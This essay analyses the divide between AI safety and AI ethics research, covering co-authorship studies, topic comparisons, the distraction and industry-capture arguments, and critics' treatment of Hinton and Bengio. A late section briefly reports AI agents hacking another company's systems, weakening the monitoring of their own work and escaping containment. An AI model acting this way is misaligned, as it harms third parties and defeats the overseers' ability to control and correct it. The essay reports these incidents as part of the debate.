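| Pair of authors | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author was more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. At seven steps, the gap between same-field and cross-field pairs was no longer statistically significant. These figures suggest a closely connected safety literature and a looser ethics one, rather than the two closed camps usually described. Ahmed and her colleagues could not make this comparison because their study of AI safety's culture excluded AI ethics. The table gives some support to the view that AI safety is unusually close-knit, though larger research teams would produce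 the same pattern.

Roytburg and Miller published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026 with the same main figures but without this appendix. That version shows that few pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author are within five steps of each other, but it omits the finding that even fewer pairs of ethics authors are.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual", since the two fields share many themes. If they are right, that would support the explanation that separate social networks caused the rift. But people who work on different problems have little reason to write together, however friendly they are. A better test would be whether researchers who study the same problem, such as how to explain a model's decisions, still avoid co-authors from the other field.

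### Which researchers count as "safety"

Many of the "safety" authors in these studies have little to do with the movement that AI ethics researchers attacked. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "explainability", "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and even "validation", all terms a computer scientist could use without having heard of effective altruism. The study also leaves out forums and company websites, where much of the movement's work appears. The gap between the movement's core and AI ethics could therefore be wider than 83.1% suggests.

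*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed papers, presents this breadth as a strength. It describes AI safety as a natural extension of safety engineering for other technologies, with an emphasis on trust, accountability and reliable performance. *AI safety* (2020), an earlier count of publications, went further and treated AI ethics as a branch of AI safety, a definition that would leave no divide to measure.

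Choosing papers by reputation gives a different result. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, mapped the 1,815 people who wrote 200 papers that people in the field regard as its canon. Over 95% of these researchers belonged to one connected network. Universities were at its centre, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the most but collaborated less with outsiders. This doesn't fit the idea that AI safety research is simply an arm of the companies. However, commenters pointed out that 200 papers is a small sample, and that researchers on nonprofit fellowships may list their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are.

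### What the two fields write about

In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of 3,550 papers. Their ethics collection contained everything from the two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, from their start in 2018 onward. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they started with the papers from *AI Safety for Everyone* and added work from 35 prominent laboratories and researchers, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. One of the two read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels for the risks it addressed. They shuffled the papers to reduce bias, but a second reader might have labelled many of them differently.

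AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study how to explain what a model is doing, whether the usual tests measure what they should, how governments could coordinate their rules, and how systems behave on data unlike their training data. They often use the same tool for different reasons. Both use autoencoders, for example, which are neural networks that learn to re-encode data and then reconstruct it. Safety researchers use them to find concepts inside a model that people can recognise, while ethics researchers use them to understand bias in how a model represents its data.

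Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics researchers write much about people's right to challenge automated decisions, software that manages workers, or data collection without consent. They also often involve the people a system affects in designing it, which safety researchers almost never do. Only safety researchers write much about AI systems that improve themselves, collude or misrepresent their reasoning.

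The counts for particular risks show that the best-known advocates in the public quarrel don't represent what most researchers in either field work on. In the safety collection, the most common label was poor modelling choices, with 282 papers. Another 120 papers dealt with instrumental goals such as gaining power, 37 with self-improving AI, and 34 with systems that resist being shut down. In the ethics collection, 843 papers dealt with bias in automated decisions, but only 40 with AI hype, 16 with the mistreatment of data workers and 14 with AI's energy use and carbon footprint. The last three are among the favourite subjects of Gebru, Bender and Hanna.

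The two fields' language has also grown more alike, mostly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this with a program that turns each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the two fields' abstracts year by year. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. Both fields have also turned to studying chatbots, which would make their vocabulary more similar even if they still disagreed.

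Silva and Oduro, who criticise AI safety for ignoring racism, found a much sharper contrast. They had language models sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to almost 1,300 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers was mainly about race.

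The definitions produced part of this contrast. Each paper could have only one label, and Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. A paper mainly about a chatbot's racial bias would therefore normally count as ethics, which almost guarantees that no safety paper is mainly about race.

Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on race, and 55% of them appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. At the mainstream conferences, roughly one paper in 590 focused on race. The neglect that critics complain about is real, but it occurs across machine learning as a whole.

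### Four ways of dealing with the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which researchers in one field can treat the other. In a revised version of their study, which covers 3,555 papers, they also measured how common each is. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna give every available paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how much it discussed the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

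| Mode | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Not engaging with the other side's ideas | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging the other side but working separately | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Looking for shared problems while being open about disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | 32 |

Disengagement makes up 95.4% of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't be used to tell whether anyone refused. A paper on fairness in bank loans that never mentions superintelligence gets the lowest engagement score, even though the researchers may have had no reason to mention it. Most of the 95.4% probably reflects ordinary specialisation.

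They see some use in all four approaches. Disengagement lets people get on with their work, and confrontation can expose whose evidence counts and how money shapes a debate. Coexistence helps build coalitions, but it can leave each field to reinvent the other's methods. They prefer bridging, but argue for it only on shared research problems. They leave open whether the two communities, or their moral outlooks, can or should unite.

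Of the 32 confrontational papers, about 24 came from AI ethics and about 8 from AI safety. Three quarters of the ethics papers never mention AI safety, but 5.5% of those that do are confrontational, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that mention ethics. Häggström noticed the same imbalance in public debate. Still, 24 papers is very few for two conferences over more than seven years. Reviewers may well have made authors tone down their attacks, so published papers probably show less ill feeling than there was. Even so, most AI ethics researchers evidently built their careers without attacking AI safety in print.

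### Separation, hostility and money

People can work apart without disliking each other, as botanists and astronomers do. High homophily, the tendency to write papers within one's own group, fits the theory that isolation caused hostility, but it fits equally well with the theory that hostility led people to avoid each other, or that they just had different interests.

Dates could help separate these possibilities, but the records start too late. Roytburg and Miller's records begin in 2020 and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's records of ethics papers in 2018, both after Crawford's 2016 attack on the fear of superintelligence. The older count in *AI safety* goes back further and shows AI ethics growing steadily since 2003, long before large donors took an interest in AI safety, but it doesn't show who worked with whom.

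Neither of the two main studies recorded who paid for the research. In *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc claims that the divide "maps almost perfectly onto a funding divide", with technology fortunes on one side and progressive foundations on the other. The argument has some force, because a proposal to study racial bias by examining a model's internal workings might seem too political to technology funders and too technical to progressive foundations. But bradleclerc also says that researchers who try to do both kinds of work basically don't exist, which is hard to reconcile with a network in which 51% of authors have mixed records. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also labelled 78 papers as using this kind of technical method for ethical ends.

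Someone could test the claim about funding, since many papers list their funders in the acknowledgements. If donors keep the fields apart, safety researchers funded by Open Philanthropy should have fewer co-authors in AI ethics than safety researchers who work on the same problems with public money. Both pairs of researchers have put their data online, so someone could also test the social network explanation by checking whether the people who wrote the 32 confrontational papers had fewer colleagues on the other side than others in their field did.

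## Whether AI safety distracts from present harms or serves industry

Critics in AI ethics have long charged that AI safety distracts people from present harms, serves the AI industry and makes speculative predictions. If these charges apply equally to a professor on a university salary and a researcher on a Moskovitz grant, the donors can't be the main reason critics make them. Experiments give little support to the idea that talk of extinction distracts the public, but they can't show whether it has diverted grants or legislators' time from AI ethics. The charge of serving industry is partly right, and events since 2016 have weakened the charge of speculation.

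### The logic of the distraction argument

Critics have made the distraction argument mostly in the press and on social media. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The argument is logically valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise.

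Swoboda and colleagues doubt that AI safety distracts from present harms or serves industry. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both that growth and the alarm about AI. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they have been in policy for many industries, but tobacco and energy executives usually played down their products' risks. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called the biased output of the company's image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline, so present harms could still embarrass a company into acting. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

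Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge of distraction is largely unsupported, though they accept that some is possible. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might be a priority on one view of the risks and pointless on another. Their evidence is a handful of examples, and one of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The four effects they consider also leave out the simplest argument, that money, talent and legislators' time are limited. They answer that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, which is true of some resources but not others.

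### Experiments on public concern

The best evidence about the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

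Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines on one topic: AI as a catastrophic threat, the harms it already causes, or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact each would have. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the average ratings. "Not significant" means the result could easily be chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they ran.

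| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it and, in the first experiment, more worried about immediate harms too. The only result in the critics' favour is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. Reading about extinction may make a biased hiring program seem less important. But the fall narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also began with the priorities AI ethics researchers would want, since they thought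 AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Hoes had no obvious wish to help AI safety. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, complains that she announced the result in a tweet that called existential risk "sci-fi doom". In a University of Zurich press release, she claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

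A much smaller survey on the EA Forum had similar results. Its author, who was taking a course on AI safety, asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias, varying which topic came first. People who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other (a correlation of 0.28). Those who answered the safety questions first were no less concerned about bias and were more supportive of policies against it. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a small distraction effect.

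In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the advocates Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk had failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about harms close to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raised concern more. If warnings of extinction made so little impression, they can't have distracted people much from other issues.

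All of this evidence predates the alarm of September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned of human extinction. Five headlines are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. But *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes a meeting with a congresswoman in New Jersey that month, where Barrett's neighbours asked both about data centres that use too many resources and about machines that improve themselves and take over the world. One meeting proves little, but these voters evidently worried about both.

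### Grants, talent and legislators' time

The experiments can't test the complaint that matters most to people who work in AI ethics, which is that AI safety takes resources they would otherwise have had. A participant can raise both ratings at once, but a foundation has to divide a limited budget.

The complaint looks weak when applied to philanthropic money. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. AI ethics' existing backers kept funding it, and the Humanity AI coalition later promised far more. If Moskovitz had not funded alignment research, he would probably have spent the money on his other causes, such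 as malaria prevention, rather than on AI ethics.

AI safety can more easily draw talent away from AI ethics. A student who takes a paid fellowship to run an AI safety group can't spend the same year studying face recognition, although nobody knows how many such students would otherwise have chosen AI ethics. The two fields also compete for limited public research funding.

The claim that AI safety distracts from present harms is most plausible when applied to legislators' time, but the evidence is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days after the order, is a better example for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk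 were about subjects related to existential risk, while democracy, human rights and fairness shared the fourth. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare the agenda to those of climate summits, which put global warming ahead of air pollution.

Some politicians have also made the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The article itself argues that people in rich countries worry about future suffering while overlooking people in poorer ones, such as Kenyans who already live with online misinformation.

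Press coverage is harder to measure, and Google searches are only a rough guide to it. Searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all rose after the burst of publicity about extinction in spring 2023. A statistical model designed to isolate the effect of interest in existential risk showed no clear effect on searches for most topics and a moderate fall for copyright. These results depend on the assumption that nothing else was driving interest in both existential risk and the other topics, which is unlikely.

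Warnings about extinction probably don't make people forget present harms, as the strong form of the distraction argument claims. A weaker form is more plausible, because AI safety and AI ethics probably do compete for a few scarce things, such as a place on a summit's agenda. They would compete whoever paid for AI safety, but more money means AI safety can compete harder.

### Hype

A familiar version of the claim that AI safety serves industry is that warnings advertise the product. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that when insiders say their work could wipe out humanity, they mean that it is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes a similar case in a business magazine, so the idea is no longer confined to the left.

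It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies' warnings serve as advertising, since the companies have kept raising money as the warnings have grown darker. But investors could have been responding to what the products do. The warnings also have a drawback that ordinary advertising does not, because frightening people about AI is likely to produce more regulation, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. A company that only wanted to look powerful could boast about its models' abilities without adding that they might kill everyone.

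### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Critics who accuse AI companies of it have two schemes in mind. In one, frightened legislators pass rules so demanding that only the largest companies can comply. In the other, companies persuade governments to let them police themselves. Evidence for one scheme is not evidence for the other, because the first needs strict laws and the second needs weak ones.

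Sam Altman's 2023 request for licensing fits the first scheme, and Deborah Raji criticised licensing at the time because it could protect companies like his. The libertarian magazine Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated. But Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed licensing, and Newsom vetoed California's bill on the largest models partly because it could burden the state's AI companies, which counts against the claim that the bill would have helped them.

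There is better evidence for the second scheme. On 29 September 2026, Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other executives signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House. Two days later, in the interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru said that the companies were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. Executives invite this criticism when they say their product could end humanity and then sign promises that nobody can enforce. However, their warnings may have made little difference. According to *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), Trump had been saying that no regulation was needed, so the companies hardly had to frighten his government into being lenient.

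Many of these critics want more regulation, but not the kind the companies propose. Noah objects to letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, warns against letting companies "launder responsibility" for tools they made. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, would use existing laws, and suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. An agreed slowdown would suit a company short of cash. But in 2017, before Anthropic existed, Amodei was already talking about getting AI developers to cooperate.

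People in the industry also promote the claim that AI safety is a front for industry. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a social media campaign that calls concern about AI a "psyop", perhaps one run on behalf of Big Tech, and reports that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have been spreading it. Johnston grants that the groups warning about AI are also well funded and deserve scepticism. Corporate figures, such as Nick Clegg when he was Meta's president of global affairs, have used the distraction argument too. Asking whether AI safety serves "the industry" is too simple, because a warning about superintelligence might help Anthropic and hurt Meta.

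### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, answered the charge that AI safety serves industry in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that experts with no ties to big companies are just as worried about AI as those inside them, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

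On the first point, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and about 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Giving catastrophe a 10% chance is not the same as predicting it, and researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer the survey. Even so, it is hard to see how a few companies could have caused such widespread fear in universities.

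Alexander's examples of individuals are also good evidence, with some qualifications. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit, but his marriage ties him to AI safety's largest funder, so he was more independent of the companies than of the donors. Daniel Kokotajlo is a stronger case because when he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

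The chronology is the most convincing part of Alexander's reply. Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI years before he had anything to sell, so his concern is unlikely to have begun as a sales pitch. In October 2013 he took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to deal with dangerous superintelligence. He did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety.

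### Sincere people who started a race

Sincerity doesn't settle whether AI safety has helped the industry, because a company can profit from a warning that its founder believes. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people giving these warnings mean them but says that this is no reason to believe them. He attributes their fear largely to the rationalist community, which he says includes practically everyone in AI safety. Shazeda Ahmed's interviews with alignment researchers showed that this is an exaggeration, and his explanation can't account for the academics in the survey. But Karpf is right to separate whether people believe their warnings from whether the warnings are true.

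Alexander's own account of OpenAI illustrates the problem. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent a catastrophic arms race. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. In Alexander's telling, Amodei led the faction that put safety first and usually lost. Although Amodei sincerely feared a race, he then left to help found Anthropic, which he runs and which became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

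Effective altruists noticed this early. After ChatGPT's release, a commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that the leaders of the AI race that people feared were all "AI Safety companies", and concluded that the AI safety community had created the race. Another suggested that effective altruists would have to give up their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". Safety-minded founders, employees and investors did help build the leading companies, and Alexander's reply does not refute that. But the first commenter overstates the community's role, since Google and others had their own reasons to build powerful AI.

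The idea that good people should build dangerous AI before bad people do still has defenders, including Alexander. Vitalik Buterin, a major donor to AI safety, attacks him for it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Alexander opposes the view that worried employees should simply quit and raise the alarm. He wants to keep open another plan, in which the more careful companies get as far ahead of their rivals as possible in building powerful AI, then use the lead to make it safer before releasing it. Buterin thinks this amounts to the openly nationalist demand that America should win the race, although Alexander's version is far more thoughtful.

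Gebru made nearly the same complaint three weeks earlier in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, an interview with Duran (2026). She described the industry's "coded message" as a promise of utopia if "the good guys" control AI and a threat of apocalypse if anyone else does. Gebru thinks the danger is imaginary and Buterin takes it seriously, but they agree that fear of AI has become an excuse for racing to build it. Their agreement makes this the best-founded version of the charge that AI safety serves industry. It is also the version most closely tied to patronage, because several of AI safety's donors invested in the companies building AI.

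Gebru's account of the companies' motives is less convincing because it would fit whether or not they sold shares, which makes it very hard to test. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were talking up the danger because they were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts, then said they were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell the shares.

### What has changed since 2016

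When Kate Crawford called the fear of superintelligence hand-wringing in 2016, the case for that fear rested almost entirely on arguments. The instrumental convergence thesis was a prediction about future systems, and nobody had seen an AI system break into other people's computers or interfere with its supervisors. A critic could fairly say that biased software was already hurting people and that rogue AI existed only in thought experiments. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the same complaint from 2023, when the *Washington Post* called existential risk "purely hypothetical" and the editors of *Nature* called talk of it "fearmongering".

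AI developers have since reported some behaviour that used to be hypothetical. Barrett recounts that in July 2026, swarms of autonomous agents that OpenAI had created hacked into another company's systems. OpenAI has disclosed other cases, including agents that weakened the monitoring of their own work. Misuse, the other main route to catastrophe that Swoboda and colleagues describe, has also become less hypothetical. In September, Anthropic reported that criminals and state-sponsored groups had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens.

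The original argument requires only that AI systems take harmful steps on the way to an ordinary goal, and they now sometimes do. It doesn't require ambition, and an agent that breaks a rule while carrying out a task may have none beyond finishing it. These incidents don't show that AI will kill everyone, and nobody has permanently lost control of an AI system.

The incidents also bear on the common reply that people could always step in. The psychologist Steven Pinker responded to the idea of a doomsday computer with "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once asked whether people wouldn't simply turn the machines off. Swoboda and colleagues argue that people could stop before anyone builds a superintelligence, but that once it exists, it might outwit anyone who tried to stop it. Agents that tamper with their own monitoring make turning the machines off look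 less dependable. Not building a superintelligence is still an option, and both Gebru and MIRI recommend something close to it.

### The critics' current answers

Gebru has not changed her mind, and told Duran that she keeps having to explain to reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". In her terms, an agent that hacks a company unasked is another faulty product, and its maker should be liable for the damage. This is a good argument for liability, but it doesn't make the danger speculative, because an unreliable system is more dangerous when it is also powerful. *Contra Scott on SURA* notes that people were talking to chatbots in 2024 and proving the Riemann hypothesis with AI in 2026.

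Other critics have conceded more. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer suing AI companies over copyright, wrote in September 2026 that media predictions of catastrophe were still stuck in science fiction. But in the same post, *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026), he accepted that AI agents were already breaking out of the environments meant to contain them. Barrett treats the chief executives' warnings as misdirection, because the executives talk as if they were passive witnesses to a danger somebody else should prevent. This objection about responsibility is strongest if the danger is real.

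Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about chatbots, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that AI poses many real risks and that constant talk of the end of the world has made them worse. On the same day, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Marcus and Christiano disagree about the size and timing of a danger, which is an ordinary scientific dispute. Marcus also defended Coxon against people spreading lies about his career, and called some of Coxon's claims true and others speculative.

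Marcus accepts more of the risk than Gebru does and is kinder to a person who warned about it, as one would expect if disagreement about AI were the main cause of the hostility. But Marcus and Butterick mainly criticise AI companies and their claims, and neither belongs to the circle of AI ethics researchers whose attacks on AI safety are best known. The incidents of 2026 have so far changed very little in that circle.

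## How critics treated university researchers compared with donor-funded ones

The best-known critics of AI safety were no gentler with professors who didn't need donors' money than with donor-funded researchers who gave the same warnings. They should have been gentler if the money caused their hostility. In 2023 they attacked Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for much the same reasons as they attacked the Future of Life Institute, and their angriest complaint about Hinton was that he had kept quiet when Google forced out his colleagues. Other AI ethics researchers have worked with these professors, and sometimes with people close to the donors.

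### Similar warnings from professors and donor-funded groups

Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and David Krueger all had university careers, and their standing did not depend on AI safety's donors. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are nonprofits funded largely by donations. Comparing how critics treated the two groups is useful only if the groups said similar things, which they mostly did.

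Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, warned early about existential risk from AI. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) argued that the danger comes from deploying a system that pursues an objective more intelligently than the people who specified it, with results they may be unable to predict or undo. The system doesn't have to become conscious and malevolent. MIRI had long argued the same. Fortune (2026) reported Russell's warning in New Delhi that civilisation could be "collateral damage" of the race to build such systems. He believed that the heads of the main AI companies wanted to stop racing but couldn't stop alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them.

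Hinton and Bengio also both signed one of the groups' own documents, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which Goudarzi (2023) reports had more than 350 signatories. Bengio had already signed another, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he said he probably wouldn't have signed the letter a year earlier but had changed his mind after AI sped up unexpectedly. These signatures make it easy to compare the professors' claims with the groups', but they also gave critics a reason to treat the professors as members of the groups.

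### Hinton's silence at Google

Hinton left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. A CNN interviewer asked him about Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired more than two years earlier. He said that it is easier to speak up after leaving a company, and that her and her colleagues' concerns were "rather different" from his and weren't "as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. A commentary in West Hawaii Today (2023) quotes his answer and contrasts him unfavourably with her.

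Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired soon after Gebru, was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade in a position of power there. In an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), she called it a privilege that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and faked pornography of women "to worry about something farther off".

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, was harsher. She had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones, and says the company forced her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said she had not seen him at any of the rallies, or heard him support the staff when Google hired a firm to fight unions. She argued that raising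 concerns works only if people can do it safely, so a senior figure who says nothing when a company punishes his colleagues helps it silence the next person.

Gebru made the same complaint about Hinton's absence. Hinton replied in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) that he had never dealt with her at Google and had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted held conflicting views about it. That is a fair reason for not taking sides on why she left, but a weaker answer to Whittaker, because he could have defended his colleagues' freedom to publish without judging the firing.

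Hinton also repeated that he thought digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he added that people needed to confront both urgently. He and Whittaker disagreed partly about the word "existential". Hinton used it to mean a threat to humanity as a whole, while Whittaker thought it stunning to deny that present harms were existential for the people who suffer them most. They also disagreed about which harms should come first and whether superintelligence was a real prospect, so a clearer definition wouldn't have ended the quarrel. Whittaker called superintelligence a "sci-fi fantasy" and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers.

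These complaints did not involve AI safety's donors. Whittaker did bring up Hinton's wealth, imagining him saying that he had millions of dollars and investments in many AI start-ups. That is resentment of Silicon Valley money, but the money was Hinton's own rather than a grant from Dustin Moskovitz. His warnings did not obviously serve his investments, either. He had put money into the AI company Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the Associated Press that talk of an extinction-level event was harmful and detached from what the models could do.

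Whittaker also objected that journalists took notice only when they heard from "the father", although women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, had given specific warnings first. Free Press dates the open letter on the white-male-dominated AI debate to 8 May 2023, within about a week of Hinton's first interviews. Its 16 signatories, all women or nonbinary people, criticised the media for relying on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain AI's dangers.

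Rumman Chowdhury, who had spoken up for Gebru in 2020 and later led Twitter's AI ethics team, explained the fear itself in a similar way. She told Rolling Stone that "Doomers" were free to worry about AI setting off a nuclear weapon because their wealth, race or sex protected them from structural inequality. The magazine used that label for Hinton, a retired professor, as well as for Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Kate Crawford had offered nearly the same theory in 2016. The theory concerns people's backgrounds, so it applies regardless of who pays their salaries.

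Hinton is an imperfect test, though, because he had spent ten years in the industry. Critics who distrusted Google had reason to distrust him even if he owed nothing to effective altruism.

### Bengio, Krueger and the Future of Life Institute

Bengio is a better test because, of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, only he hadn't taken a job at a technology giant. He had also warned for years about biased data, lost jobs and automated weapons, so it was hard to accuse him of noticing AI's harms only when they threatened people like himself.

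Around May 2023, Bengio published a blog post on how AI systems might go rogue. Gebru responded in a Mastodon thread that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle. Her evidence was that he had prominently cited Nick Bostrom. She reproduced Bostrom's racist 1996 email and told people in the field to clean their own house before trying to save humanity. She did not accuse Bengio of taking anyone's money. In the same thread, she attacked the Future of Life Institute, again for citing Bostrom, and described Elon Musk as its co-founder, though he was a donor and adviser.

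Gebru, Mitchell, and the podcasters Emily Bender and Alex Hanna have each criticized both a professor and the Future of Life Institute or one of its founders, so a reader can compare how the same critic treated both.

| Critic | About a professor | About the institute or its co-founder |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 2023 | Hinton is privileged to be able to skip over present harms | Ignoring present harms is a privilege; the pause letter benefits the institute's supporters |
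| Gebru, 2023 | Bengio cites Bostrom and has joined the TESCREAL bundle | The institute cites Bostrom; Musk is behind it |
| Bender and Hanna, 2026 | Krueger relies on tests that mean little outside the laboratory | Max Tegmark treats interactive fiction as evidence |

Each critic made much the same main objection to the university researchers as to the donor-funded ones. Mitchell and Gebru also criticized the institute for its backers, but they would have had plenty of other criticisms without that. The third comparison is the weakest, because Tegmark is himself a university professor and he and Krueger were on the same panel.

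Reporters were often keener than the critics to mention the donors. In an AFP story that NDTV published, AFP itself used the phrase "Musk-funded". The story quotes Bender calling the pause letter a "hot mess" full of hype, and arguing that the danger was AI concentrating power in people's hands, not AI becoming too powerful. Her objection would apply equally to a letter from a university.

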